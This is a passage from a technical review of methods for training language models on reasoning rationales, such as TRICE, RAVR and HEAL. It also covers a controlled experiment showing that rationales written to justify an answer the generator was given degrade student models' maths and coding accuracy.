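| Human rationales | – | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| TRICE, starting from human-written examples | 76.7% | 77.7% |

TRICE beat STaR by 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 21 on GSM8K. It also found a correct rationale for about 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks, whereas STaR found none for 8% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions and 20% of the GSM8K questions.

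On GSM8K, TRICE scored 16 points higher than training on human rationales. Phan and colleagues suggest that a model imitating human solutions mostly learns how people phrase things, because specifying the wording takes far more information than specifying the reasoning. The model also overfitted to the human solutions so badly that the researchers stopped its training after 1,000 steps instead of 5,000.

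TRICE outperformed rejection sampling on BIG-Bench Hard, but on GSM8K plain rejection sampling scored 77.9%, slightly above the best TRICE run, although the paper's summary lists it among the baselines that TRICE outperforms. This fits the theory, since rejection sampling draws from the exact posterior and TRICE only approximates it. TRICE's memory of old successes is most useful when new ones are rare, and they aren't on GSM8K. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, four attempts will all fail less than 3% of the time. TRICE did reach high accuracy on the training problems much faster for the same amount of compute.

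Even the BIG-Bench Hard result may overstate TRICE's advantage. Phan and colleagues ran rejection sampling at the learning rate they had chosen for TRICE. On GSM8K, the same rate made rejection sampling unstable, and they had to reduce it tenfold. Two tasks also account for over two-fifths of the 8-point gap in average score. On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no puzzle about who is telling the truth, TRICE scored 99% and rejection sampling 48%, about what guessing would give. On a task about geometric shapes, the scores were 92% and 48%.

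TRICE beat training on answers alone by only 2.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, and it failed on some tasks. In multi-step arithmetic it scored 2%, compared with 49% for training on answers alone. Starting from human-written examples raised its score to 59%. TRICE can only learn from reasoning the model already produces, so it may have almost nothing to reinforce if that reasoning is poor at the start.

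### False positives in the posterior

The checker defines the posterior, so the posterior includes any bad reasoning that the checker accepts. In the invented example, lucky answers make up 19% of the posterior and have the largest importance weight. Weighting the prompted texts correctly would raise the share of lucky answers from 5% to 19%, which is their share of the model's own correct attempts. Exact sampling prevents the student from learning to justify a known answer, but it does not remove bad reasoning that the model produces unaided.

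Phan and colleagues found such cases in TRICE's output. One question asks how many letters are in Samantha's last name, which has three fewer letters than Bobbie's. If Bobbie took two letters off hers, it would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's name has ten and Samantha's has seven. The model counted five letters for Jamie, doubled that to ten and forgot about the two letters Bobbie took off. The errors cancelled out, and it answered seven.

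"Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference" reports that false positives, in which flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer, were much less common on GSM8K than on the mostly multiple-choice BIG-Bench Hard. It suggests that they didn't prevent the model from improving on most tasks, but its evaluation measured only answers and did not formally assess the reasoning.

If the checker *c*(*z*, *y*) also required every step to be valid, the same derivation would give a posterior containing only sound rationales. The acceptance rate would be lower, however, and for problems where it is zero, there is no posterior to sample and TRICE has only the guide's rationale. Such problems are the main reason to condition on the answer. A later method, RAVR, comes with a proof that this conditioning raises the expected usefulness of the reasoning.

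## RAVR: learning from the answer to unsolved problems

Rejection sampling produces no training data from a problem the model never solves, and GRPO gets no training signal from it. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose using the answer to make such problems learnable. They borrow from cognitive science the argument that explaining why a given answer is right tends to be easier than finding it. A learner who knows the answer can skip most of the search and concentrate on connecting the question to the answer. Knowing the answer also helps the learner notice mistakes, avoid overthinking and work backward to what must be true.

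### Explaining answers the model could not find

Lin and colleagues first tested this idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They collected 50 questions that the model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The questions came from CrossThink-QA, a dataset covering science, economics and other subjects. They then put the answer to each question in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. GPT-5 judged 28 of the 50 explanations to be logically sound and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer.

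In the expanded version of *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a question about which of ten renewable energy sources has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces. Without the answer, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric power and 50–60% for geothermal, so it chose hydroelectric. With "geothermal" in the prompt, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and 60–70% for geothermal. The team considers the second set of estimates more accurate and the reasoning careful. But the model may also have adjusted its figures until geothermal ranked highest, and we can't tell from the text alone which happened. The difference may not matter much for a student model, since it needs the better figures either way.

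The GPT-5 verdicts are also uncertain. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave reasoning models maths solutions with valid answers and deliberately planted flaws in the reasoning. GPT-5 graded only 51.6% of them correctly. If it were as lenient in the pilot and passed every sound explanation, only 7 or 8 of the 28 passes would be sound. That estimate is probably too harsh, because the models usually caught circular reasoning, which is the flaw to expect most from a generator that knows the answer. They did worst when an essential step was missing.

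A larger check by Lin and colleagues gave a lower pass rate. Qwen3-1.7B failed 85 of 500 random CrossThink-QA questions in all eight attempts. The model then wrote eight explanations of the answer to each of these 85 questions, and GPT-5.1 judged 32% of the explanations both sound and independent of the answer. At least one explanation passed for 53 of the 85 questions, so the model could usually explain an answer it had failed to find, but it needed several tries. Most of the flawed explanations would also have passed an answer checker.

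*RAVR* reports that the explanations were still better than the model's unaided attempts at the same questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.1 rated the explanations 2.75 for overall quality on average, and the unaided attempts 1.97. This comparison is biased towards the explanations, because the team had selected questions on which every unaided attempt was wrong. But 16% of the explanations got the most severe score for reasoning backward from a conclusion, compared with 4% of the unaided attempts.

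*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from knowing the answer. The team tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1, on finding wrong steps in a solution and on writing good reasoning. Adding the answer to the prompt made no consistent difference, except on a task about whether one sentence implies another, where all four models wrote better reasoning. However, the team didn't restrict its tests to questions the models had failed, and a model that would have found the answer anyway has little to gain from seeing it.

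### The proof

Lin and colleagues also prove, in four steps, that conditioning on the answer improves the average rationale in a specific sense.

1. Let *s*(*z*) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing rationale *z*. This is the measure of how useful the rationale is.
2. Let *m* be the average of *s*(*z*) over the rationales the model writes without seeing the answer. This is the model's overall chance of reaching the answer, or its acceptance rate.
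3. By Bayes' rule, as in the derivation for TRICE, the posterior probability of a rationale is *p*(*z* | *x*) · *s*(*z*) / *m*. Rationales with above-average *s* therefore become more probable, and the rest become less so.
4. Averaging *s* over the posterior gives E[*s*²] / *m*. Since E[*s*²] equals *m*² + Var(*s*), the new average is

*m* + Var(*s*) / *m*

A variance is never negative, so the average cannot fall.

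Suppose 90% of a model's rationales have a 0.1 chance of leading to the answer and 10% have a 0.9 chance. The average chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the variance is 0.0576. Conditioning on the answer raises the average to 0.18 + 0.0576 / 0.18 = 0.50, because the rationales with a 0.9 chance then make up half of the total instead of a tenth.

The gain is much larger on harder problems. If one rationale in a thousand has a 0.9 chance of leading to the correct answer and the others have a 0.0001 chance, conditioning on the answer raises the average from 0.001 to 0.81. But if every rationale has the same low chance, the variance is zero and the answer doesn't help.

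### Whether a prompted model samples the posterior

The algebra is correct, but it applies only to the posterior. *RAVR* uses the same symbol for the posterior and for the answer-prompted distribution *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*), and the proof does not show that the two are the same.

Korman trained a separate "inverse model" to approximate the posterior. Its training examples were correct attempts that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model had made without seeing the answer, with the answer then added to the input. With ordinary fine-tuning, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, probably because the answer is so short compared with the reasoning. Korman therefore added a second loss that trains the inverse model to give correct attempts a higher probability than incorrect ones.

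The table gives the chance that one rationale leads the original model to the correct answer. Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. Hard problems are those the original model solves in at most 25% of attempts.

| | Answer-blind rationales | Inverse model's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all problems | 59% | 71% |
| Countdown, hard problems | 9% | 45% |
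| GSM8K, all problems | 82% | 78% |
| GSM8K, hard problems | 7% | 15% |

Across all of GSM8K, the average fell by 4 points. The proof shows that, apart from sampling error, this can't happen with the exact posterior, so even a model trained to match the posterior doesn't fully match it. A model that is only given the answer in its prompt has no such guarantee.

The gains on hard problems are still real. Korman attributes the difference between the two tasks to the form of the answer. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which shows much of the solution's structure, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Explaining an answer is therefore easier than finding it only to the extent that the answer reveals something about the solution.

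Korman's rationales also helped in training. After reinforcement learning had stopped improving the original model, one round of fine-tuning that included the inverse model's rationales raised accuracy on hard Countdown problems from 8% to 19%. This fine-tuning beat rejection sampling on every measure of performance on hard Countdown problems, but the gains on GSM8K were smaller. Continuing with GRPO on new problems reached 23%, but needed the extra sampling that reinforcement learning requires.

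Another obstacle is that a prompt puts the answer before the reasoning, whereas in an answer-blind solution it comes after. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) acknowledges this mismatch but still prefers prompting, because training a separate model adds a lot of overhead. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid the mismatch by using masked diffusion models, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text. They put the answer at the end and have the model fill in the reasoning before it. The resulting rationales were judged correct more often than those the same models wrote with the answer as a hint at the start. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the infilled rationales raised its GSM8K accuracy by 14.9%, compared with 13.4% for human-written solutions.

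### Useful reasoning can still be unsound

The proof also does not establish whether a rationale is sound, because *s*(*z*) measures only how strongly the text points to the answer. The sentence "Jeff gets 80 dollars" would score close to 1 on the problem of Jeff and Brad without giving any reason. Korman makes the same point about the inverse model, which could score well by repeating the answer.

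*KLEAR* (2026), a project that builds Korean-language tests, shows how easily *s* reaches its maximum. GPT-5.4 was given the correct answers to 150 questions and wrote a rationale for each. The researchers deleted every explicit statement of the answer and asked GPT-5.4 to answer the questions using what was left. It got all 150 right, compared with 118 without the rationales. The researchers wanted to check that the rationales contain enough information to identify the answer, and this result shows that they do. It doesn't show that the steps are valid.

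Sound rationales tend to score higher. On the 85 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed, Lin and colleagues measured how much each kind of rationale raised the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the model's unaided attempts. The average increase was 4.97 for rationales that were sound and independent of the answer. Among unsound rationales, it was 3.27 for those that showed signs that the model had seen the answer and 2.09 for those that didn't. Unsound rationales therefore still earn substantial credit under a reward based on *s*, apparently more when they leak the answer.

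### How RAVR trains a model

RAVR stands for Reference-Answer-guided Variational Reasoning. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which one model does all the writing, with two different prompts:

1. The model reasons about the question without seeing the answer, as it will have to after training.
2. The same model sees the question and the answer, thinks about why the answer is right, and then writes an explanation. The prompt asks for a first-person monologue that reads as if the writer were solving the problem for the first time. It allows corrections and backtracking but forbids any hint that the writer knew the answer.
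3. RAVR places this monologue where the model's reasoning would normally go in an answer-blind response. It then adds "The answer is" and measures the probability of the correct answer.
4. The update rewards monologues that make the answer more probable than the answer-blind reasoning does. It also brings the two kinds of reasoning closer together and continues to train the answer-blind reasoning directly.

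The first-person style matters because an ordinary explanation is short and direct, while a reasoning model's thinking is exploratory. Without the style instruction, the model would learn from text unlike what it normally writes when solving a problem.

The method rests on an inequality that holds for any distribution *q* of answer-conditioned rationales:

log *m* ≥ E[log *s*(*z*)] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

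where *p* is the distribution of answer-blind rationales and the average is over rationales from *q*. The first term on the right is higher when the rationales lead to the answer. The second is a penalty for writing rationales that the unaided model would rarely produce. The example with chances of 0.1 and 0.9 shows how the two balance. There, log *m* is log 0.18, or −1.71.

| Share of good rationales from *q* | Average log *s* | KL divergence | Right-hand side |
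|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, same as the unaided model | −2.08 | 0 | −2.08 |
| 50%, same as the posterior | −1.20 | 0.51 | −1.71 |
| 100% | −0.11 | 2.30 | −2.41 |

The right-hand side is highest when *q* equals the posterior. A generator that writes only good rationales does worse, because its rationales are too far from what the unaided model can imitate. RAVR's training method is therefore easier to defend than the proof that motivates it, since the prompted model doesn't need to sample from the posterior at the start if training pushes it in that direction.

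In practice, Lin and colleagues replace the first term with a reward that depends on how the answer-blind reasoning performs:

*R*(*z*) = max(0, log *s*(*z*) − E[log *s*(*z*′)])

where *z*′ is an answer-blind rationale. In the example, the answer-blind average is −2.08, so a good rationale earns −0.11 + 2.08, or about 1.98 before rounding. A poor one has a log *s* of −2.30 and earns zero. RAVR also multiplies the KL term by this reward, so the model isn't drawn toward explanations that are no better than its own attempts. These changes are meant to stabilise training, but they mean that RAVR no longer maximises the exact bound.

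### Results and ablations

Lin and colleagues compared RAVR with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes which problems it samples during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on either CrossThink-QA or 5,000 problems from DeepMath-103K. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering a broad range of academic subjects.

| Training data and method | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Four maths benchmarks | All six |
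|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.46% | 53.48% | 37.08% | 37.21% |
| CrossThink-QA, GRPO | 34.97% | 55.18% | 42.65% | 43.46% |
| CrossThink-QA, DAPO | 35.35% | 54.75% | 41.13% | 42.44% |
| CrossThink-QA, RAVR | 40.91% | 55.88% | 42.92% | 44.75% |
| DeepMath, GRPO | 33.21% | 54.55% | 43.04% | 43.32% |
| DeepMath, DAPO | 34.84% | 55.25% | 43.87% | 44.26% |
| DeepMath, RAVR | 34.60% | 55.50% | 45.00% | 45.02% |

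RAVR's best result is 40.91% on GPQA-Diamond, 5.56 points above DAPO, which amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 198. The gains on the other benchmarks are much smaller. RAVR's average over all six benchmarks is about 1 point higher than its best competitor's with either training set.

Part of the improvement on GPQA-Diamond may come from shorter responses. The untrained model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and its responses averaged 6,948 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many were probably cut off before they finished. RAVR reduced the average to 4,177 tokens, while DAPO's was 5,991. But GRPO's responses were nearly as short as RAVR's, at 4,581 tokens, and RAVR still scored almost 6 points higher.

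Response length is a bigger concern in the experiment on Qwen3-8B, where RAVR averaged 38.4% on five benchmarks and GRPO 29.4%. The team suggests that RAVR may become more effective as models get stronger, but they limited responses to 2,048 tokens in this experiment. That limit would give a large advantage to a method that teaches a model to be brief. After GRPO, the 8B model scored only 26% on GPQA-Diamond, whereas the smaller Qwen3-4B had scored 50% with the longer limit. On Qwen3-4B, RAVR averaged 61.1% and GRPO 60.1%.

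The ablations, in which the team removed one component at a time, show that showing the answer is not enough by itself:

- Without the reward for better explanations, RAVR did worse than GRPO on both training sets. The KL term then pulled the model toward explanations that nothing had improved.
- Without the comparison to answer-blind reasoning, RAVR brought only marginal gains, because an explanation could earn a reward without being better than the model's own attempts.
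- Without the first-person instruction, training became unstable.
- Without direct training of the answer-blind reasoning, performance suffered, especially in maths.

Removing the KL term had a less clear effect. The model still improved slightly on the maths data. The team attributes this to the answer doing little there beyond flagging errors and preventing overthinking, which fits Korman's finding that a single number gives the generator little information.

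### When the explanation needs facts

The pilot asked a judge whether an explanation was convincing. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, uses a stricter test that compares explanations with reference reasoning step by step. It uses questions that require several facts, drawn from HotpotQA (with reasoning annotations from R4C) and MuSiQue.

The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model had answered correctly by itself. The model commonly left out key facts, followed a faulty line of reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Adding supporting evidence to the prompt substantially improved the explanations on HotpotQA, but the effect on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent.

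Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born, and the answer is Denmark. The answer doesn't identify the director, so a model that can't recall the name can pick the wrong person, state that this person was born in Denmark, and still reach the correct answer. Reasoning backward from the answer can replace a search through possible steps, but it can't supply a missing fact. Evidence can supply that fact, which would explain the improvement on HotpotQA.

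An explanation that doesn't match the reference isn't always wrong, since a question can have more than one valid line of reasoning. But missing facts and faulty steps are defects. The result also suggests that the pilot's pass rate may not carry over to questions that depend on specific knowledge.

### HEAL: giving the hint only where the model gets stuck

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer to rescue failed attempts and then filters the results. The generator is Qwen3-32B, the student models are smaller, and the training set is 919 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023.

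The generator first attempts each problem 30 times without seeing the answer. If fewer than 15 attempts succeed, it makes 30 more with the answer in its prompt. If at most one of the original attempts succeeded, HEAL also tries to repair ten failed attempts by generating 20 new continuations of each.

To decide where a repair should start, HEAL measures the average entropy of the generator's next-token probabilities in each step. It finds the largest increase from one step to the next within the first third of the attempt and cuts the text just before that point. HEAL then gives the generator the answer, and the generator continues from the cut. The beginning of the rationale is therefore still text that the generator wrote without the answer.

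The filter uses a different measure, based on the idea that a shortcut is a surprising step that suddenly makes the answer obvious. For each step, HEAL calculates

*R*ₜ = perplexity of the step / (−log *p*(*y* | text so far) + 0.01)

Perplexity is high when the generator assigns the step's wording a low probability, and the denominator is small when the answer has become nearly certain. A step with a perplexity of 3 that leaves the answer with a probability of 0.2 scores about 1.9. A step such as "Since the reference answer is 36" might have a perplexity of 20, leave the answer with a probability of 0.99, and score about 1,000. HEAL ignores the last two steps, scores each rationale by its worst remaining step, and discards the worst 20% of rationales.

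A real insight can look like a shortcut on this measure, because both can be unexpected and make the answer clear. GPT-5.4 checked 30 of the discarded rationales and found 13 acceptable. It also found problems in 8 of 30 repaired rationales before filtering and 3 of 30 afterward. These samples are small, and the improvement is probably overstated. If 17 in 30 of the fifth that filtering discards were bad, filtering would reduce the share of bad repairs from 27% to about 19%, not to the 10% found in the sample.

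Zhang and colleagues compared HEAL with rejection sampling that used the same number of attempts per problem. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 51.1% across five benchmarks after rejection sampling and 58.9% after HEAL. The gains for the other two students were 6.1 and 2.8 points.

Not all of this gain comes from showing the answer, because HEAL also trains on easier material first and adds the rescued rationales in stages. HEAL reports that its average fell to 54.7% when all the data was mixed together from the start. That is still 3.6 points above rejection sampling, and this margin is the fairer measure of what the rescued data contributed. Removing the filter lowered the average to 54.2%, removing the repairs but keeping the ordinary hints lowered it to 54.4%, and choosing the cutting point at random lowered it only to 56.1%. The reported variation comes only from repeated sampling of the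 trained models, so it doesn't show how much these scores would change if the training were repeated.

In HEAL's comparison, one student gets extra rationales for problems that rejection sampling mostly fails to solve, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answer. Lee and colleagues found that seeing the answer was harmful when both training sets covered the same problems.

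## A controlled test of showing the answer to the generator

In their July 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the generator, the problems, the answer checker and the training recipe the same. They changed only whether the prompt gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. Every rationale in both training sets ended in the correct answer, but students trained on the answer-conditioned set did far worse at maths and programming.

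### The design

The generator was Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, meaning one that writes long, exploratory reasoning before it answers. The experiment had four steps.

1. Qwen3-8B made two attempts at each maths problem with each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6.
2. A program checked the final answers, and the team kept the first correct rationale from each prompt.
3. The team dropped every problem that did not have a correct rationale from both prompts. This left 935 problems, each with one answer-blind and one answer-conditioned rationale.
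4. One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the answer-blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones. In both cases the input was the question alone.

Training consisted of one pass through 935 examples in batches of 48, which is only about 20 parameter updates. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds. Minerva is a set of university-level science problems. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ contain short Python programming tasks, for which the team built a separate pair of training sets.

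| Benchmark | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6% | 72.5% | 20.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| MBPP+ | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 72.8% | 63.6% | 9.2 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Answer-blind training left that score about the same, while answer-conditioned training more than quadrupled the error rate. In the first run, 86 of the 500 problems were solved only by the answer-blind student, and 8 only by the answer-conditioned student. The answer-conditioned student scored 15.6 to 16.6 points lower than the answer-blind student in every run.

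The loss grows with difficulty, from about 5 points on grade-school problems to 27 on AIME, or roughly 16 of its 60 problems. It also grows with difficulty within MATH-500. The loss is 20.1 points on the 262 hardest problems and 16.2 on the whole set, so it must be about 12 on the other 238. Minerva fits the trend less well, because the answer-blind student scored lower on it than on AIME, yet the loss was less than half as large.

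### Length, unfinished answers and other models

The answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter, so the student trained on them might have learned to think too little. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained another student. That student scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the answer-conditioned student's lower score.

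Some of the loss came from responses that never reached an answer. In one run, 42 of the answer-conditioned student's 500 responses to MATH-500 had no readable final answer or never ended their reasoning, compared with 4 of the answer-blind student's. A longer token limit did not close the gap between the students, which was widest at about 8,000 tokens and still around 16 points at the full limit of 32,768. On problems that both students finished, the answer-conditioned one scored 7.3 to 9.5 points lower, so about half of the loss came from wrong answers.

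In programming, the answer in the prompt was a complete working program, and a rationale passed if its code satisfied all the tests. The team had 379 matched pairs from the MBPP training problems. The results varied more than in maths. The loss on MBPP+ was 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points in the three runs, and the difference on HumanEval+ was only 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. Length again made no difference. With answer-blind rationales cut to match in length, the MBPP+ score was 70.7%, compared with 59.2% for the answer-conditioned ones in the same two runs.

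The programming rationales also show how heavily the generator leaned on what it had seen. Of the answer-conditioned ones, 92.1% contained a word-for-word fragment of the reference program somewhere in the reasoning, and 13.0% had one in the first fifth. For answer-blind rationales the figures were 12.2% and 1.3%. (They are not zero because two correct solutions to a short task often share a line.)

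Answer-conditioned training also led to lower scores than answer-blind training when a different model wrote the rationales. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rationales from two unrelated models, each in a single run. With rationales from Nemotron-8B, a Llama-based model from Nvidia, the student scored 94.0% after answer-blind training and 79.2% after answer-conditioned training. With rationales from GLM-Z1-9B, which is from another family, the scores were 93.0% and 82.8%.

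These results also count against the idea that answer-conditioned rationales do damage mainly because they are unfamiliar to the model. Qwen3-8B already assigns high probability to its own answer-blind rationales, so training on them may hardly change it, while any unfamiliar text might do some damage. Unfamiliar text does seem to do a little, since training on the original solutions in the team's wider dataset brought Qwen3-8B down to 90.8%. But answer-blind rationales from the two other models lowered its score by only 1 or 2 points, far less than the answer-conditioned rationales that Qwen3-8B wrote itself.

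A smaller student gave less stable results. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales, lost 16.8 points in one run and 4.0 in another, and gained 0.2 in the third.

### Stating the answer before deriving it

Lee and colleagues looked for the feature of the text that caused the harm. Their main measure is the answer-first rate, the share of rationales that state the correct answer within their first fifth. It was about 47% for the answer-conditioned rationales and 26% for the answer-blind ones. The difference was larger in the first twentieth of the text, where 41.9% of the answer-conditioned rationales and 13.3% of the answer-blind ones had already given the answer.

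They then split the 935 problems into two groups by whether the answer-conditioned rationale stated the answer early. They also trained on the answer-blind rationales for each group, because the two groups of problems might differ in other ways. The table gives MATH-500 scores from the first of three runs.

| Training problems | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
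| 438 problems, answer stated early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| 497 problems, answer stated later or never | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The early-answer rationales did about three and a half times as much damage as the others. To isolate the effect of the rationales from that of the problems, the team subtracted the difference between the two answer-blind students from the difference between the two answer-conditioned ones:

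(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points

This figure averaged 16.9 points over three runs. The student trained on early-answer rationales also failed to finish most often, giving no usable answer to 15.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% to 1.6% for the other three students.

As a more direct test, Lee and colleagues deleted the line in which the answer first appears from each of the 438 early-answer rationales. The line was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the rationale. They changed nothing else and trained again. The score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which recovers 83% of the gap to the answer-blind student. So most of the reasoning after that line was usable training data once the line was removed.

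An early answer is not harmful in itself, though. For the 438 problems in the first group, nearly half of the answer-blind rationales also stated the answer in their first fifth, and the student trained on them scored 94.0%. These early answers presumably come mostly from problems with a short derivation, where the generator reaches the answer quickly and then spends a long time checking it. The answer-first rate measures where the answer appears, but not whether any working supports it. In an answer-conditioned rationale, an answer in the first few lines is more likely to have been copied from the prompt.

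This fits the mismatch that Lee and colleagues and others had suspected. If a rationale starts by stating the answer, the student learns to state an answer before it has any basis for one, and then to justify that guess.

The trained students do behave somewhat like this. Given only the question, the answer-conditioned student stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of its response 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the untrained model. On problems that both students got right, the rates were 45.4% for the answer-conditioned student and 35.6% for the answer-blind one. When the answer-conditioned student was wrong, it had stated its answer that early 74.2% of the time. But this measure exaggerates the difference between the students, because the answer-conditioned student's responses were also longer, and a sentence at a given distance from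 the start is more likely to fall within the first fifth of a longer text. If the cutoff is a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on problems that both students got right shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports a cruder version of the habit. The student learned from a copy of itself that could see extra information, and it began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in its own prompt. These mentions grew more frequent over 100 training steps, while the student's accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

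### The request to justify

In the main experiment, the answer-conditioned prompt both showed the generator the answer and asked it to justify that answer. To separate the effects of these two changes, Lee and colleagues wrote three more prompts that contained the answer but asked the generator to do something other than justify it.

| Prompt | Loss on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 16.2 |
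| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, with neutral wording (two versions) | 1.3 and 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from asking the model to justify the answer. Showing the answer without that request lowers the score by about a point. The true drop may be slightly larger, because the two neutral versions used a more memory-efficient form of training, and one answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2%, about a point above the usual result.

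Lee and colleagues recommend the derive-first instruction when the answer has to be in the prompt. On these figures, it removes nearly three-quarters of the loss and keeps all the training examples. Oddly, the prompt that forbids stating the answer early did worse than two prompts without that rule. Perhaps the instruction to hold the answer back draws the generator's attention to it.

The neutral prompts look like the better choice, but the generator may have written good rationales with them because it ignored the answer and solved the problem as usual. The experiment can't rule this out, since the generator could solve all 935 problems unaided. On a problem it can't solve, a generator that ignores the answer will fail again, so showing it the answer won't help. Nobody has yet measured how many failed problems a generator would solve with a neutral prompt.

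The result is also relevant to RAVR, whose prompt is similar to the harmful request. But RAVR rewards an explanation only if it improves on the model's own attempts, a safeguard that a fixed file of fine-tuning examples lacks.

### Forecasting the loss

Before any training, a developer can measure how much the answer-first rate rises when the prompt includes the answer. This requires the known answers and a small sample of rationales from both prompts. Lee and colleagues did this for eight thinking models, then trained each model on its own rationales. They fitted a straight line to the models they had already tested and used it to forecast the loss for four others.

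| Model | No fine-tuning | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss | Rise in answer-first rate | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 | 26.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 | 26.6 | – |
| Nemotron-8B | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 | 20.8 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
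| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 | 11.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 | −0.2 | – |

Each extra point in the answer-first rate goes with about one more point of lost accuracy. The correlation is 0.96, but with only eight models it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.99. All four forecasts were within about 5 points of the actual results. The correlation is still 0.91 after adjusting for starting accuracy, which matters because stronger models also tended to lose more, and that alone could have produced the pattern.

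I would put less weight on the bottom row than the fit does.

Answer-blind training lowered the Llama-based DeepSeek model's score by 12 points, so its small loss may only mean that either kind of fine-tuning damages it. Excluding this model barely changes the correlation. The team also left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise in answer-first rate and a predicted loss of 47 points. Both of its students scored below 5%, usually because they kept generating text without giving an answer, so the relationship remains untested where the predicted losses are largest.

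Six of the eight rows come from single training runs. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-1.7B comparison with four times as many problems, the loss was 24.8 points instead of 29.8, which gives a rough idea of how much these figures can vary.

Answer-conditioned training raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, from 79.6% to 82.4%. Answer-blind training on the same problems raised it much further, but a developer who had tried only answer-conditioned training would have seen a gain and had no reason to suspect a problem.

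### What rescue costs

Developers are more likely to add answer-conditioned rationales for problems the model got wrong than to replace good answer-blind rationales with them. In STaR, this kind of rescue raised GPT-J's score on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points. To test this use, Lee and colleagues built a STaR-style training set by adding rescued rationales to all the correct answer-blind ones.

| Student | Rescued share of the training set | Answer-blind only | With rescue | Cost in points |
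|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 1.5 |

Adding the rescued problems made both students worse, even though both kept all their answer-blind data. The drops were smaller than the main experiment would suggest. If harm were proportional to the share of answer-conditioned text, Qwen3-8B would have lost about 7.4 points (45.8% of 16.2) and the DeepSeek model about 2.0. Lee and colleagues think the students also learned something new from the rescued problems, and that this offset part of the harm. The first row is a single run and the second an average of two, so a drop of 1.5 points is not very reliable.

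In the HEAL experiment, by contrast, training on rescued data helped. This could be because HEAL's students had much more to learn, whereas Qwen3-8B was already at 95%. It could also be because HEAL filtered out rationales with suspicious jumps to the answer, which, based on Lee and colleagues' evidence, should help a lot.

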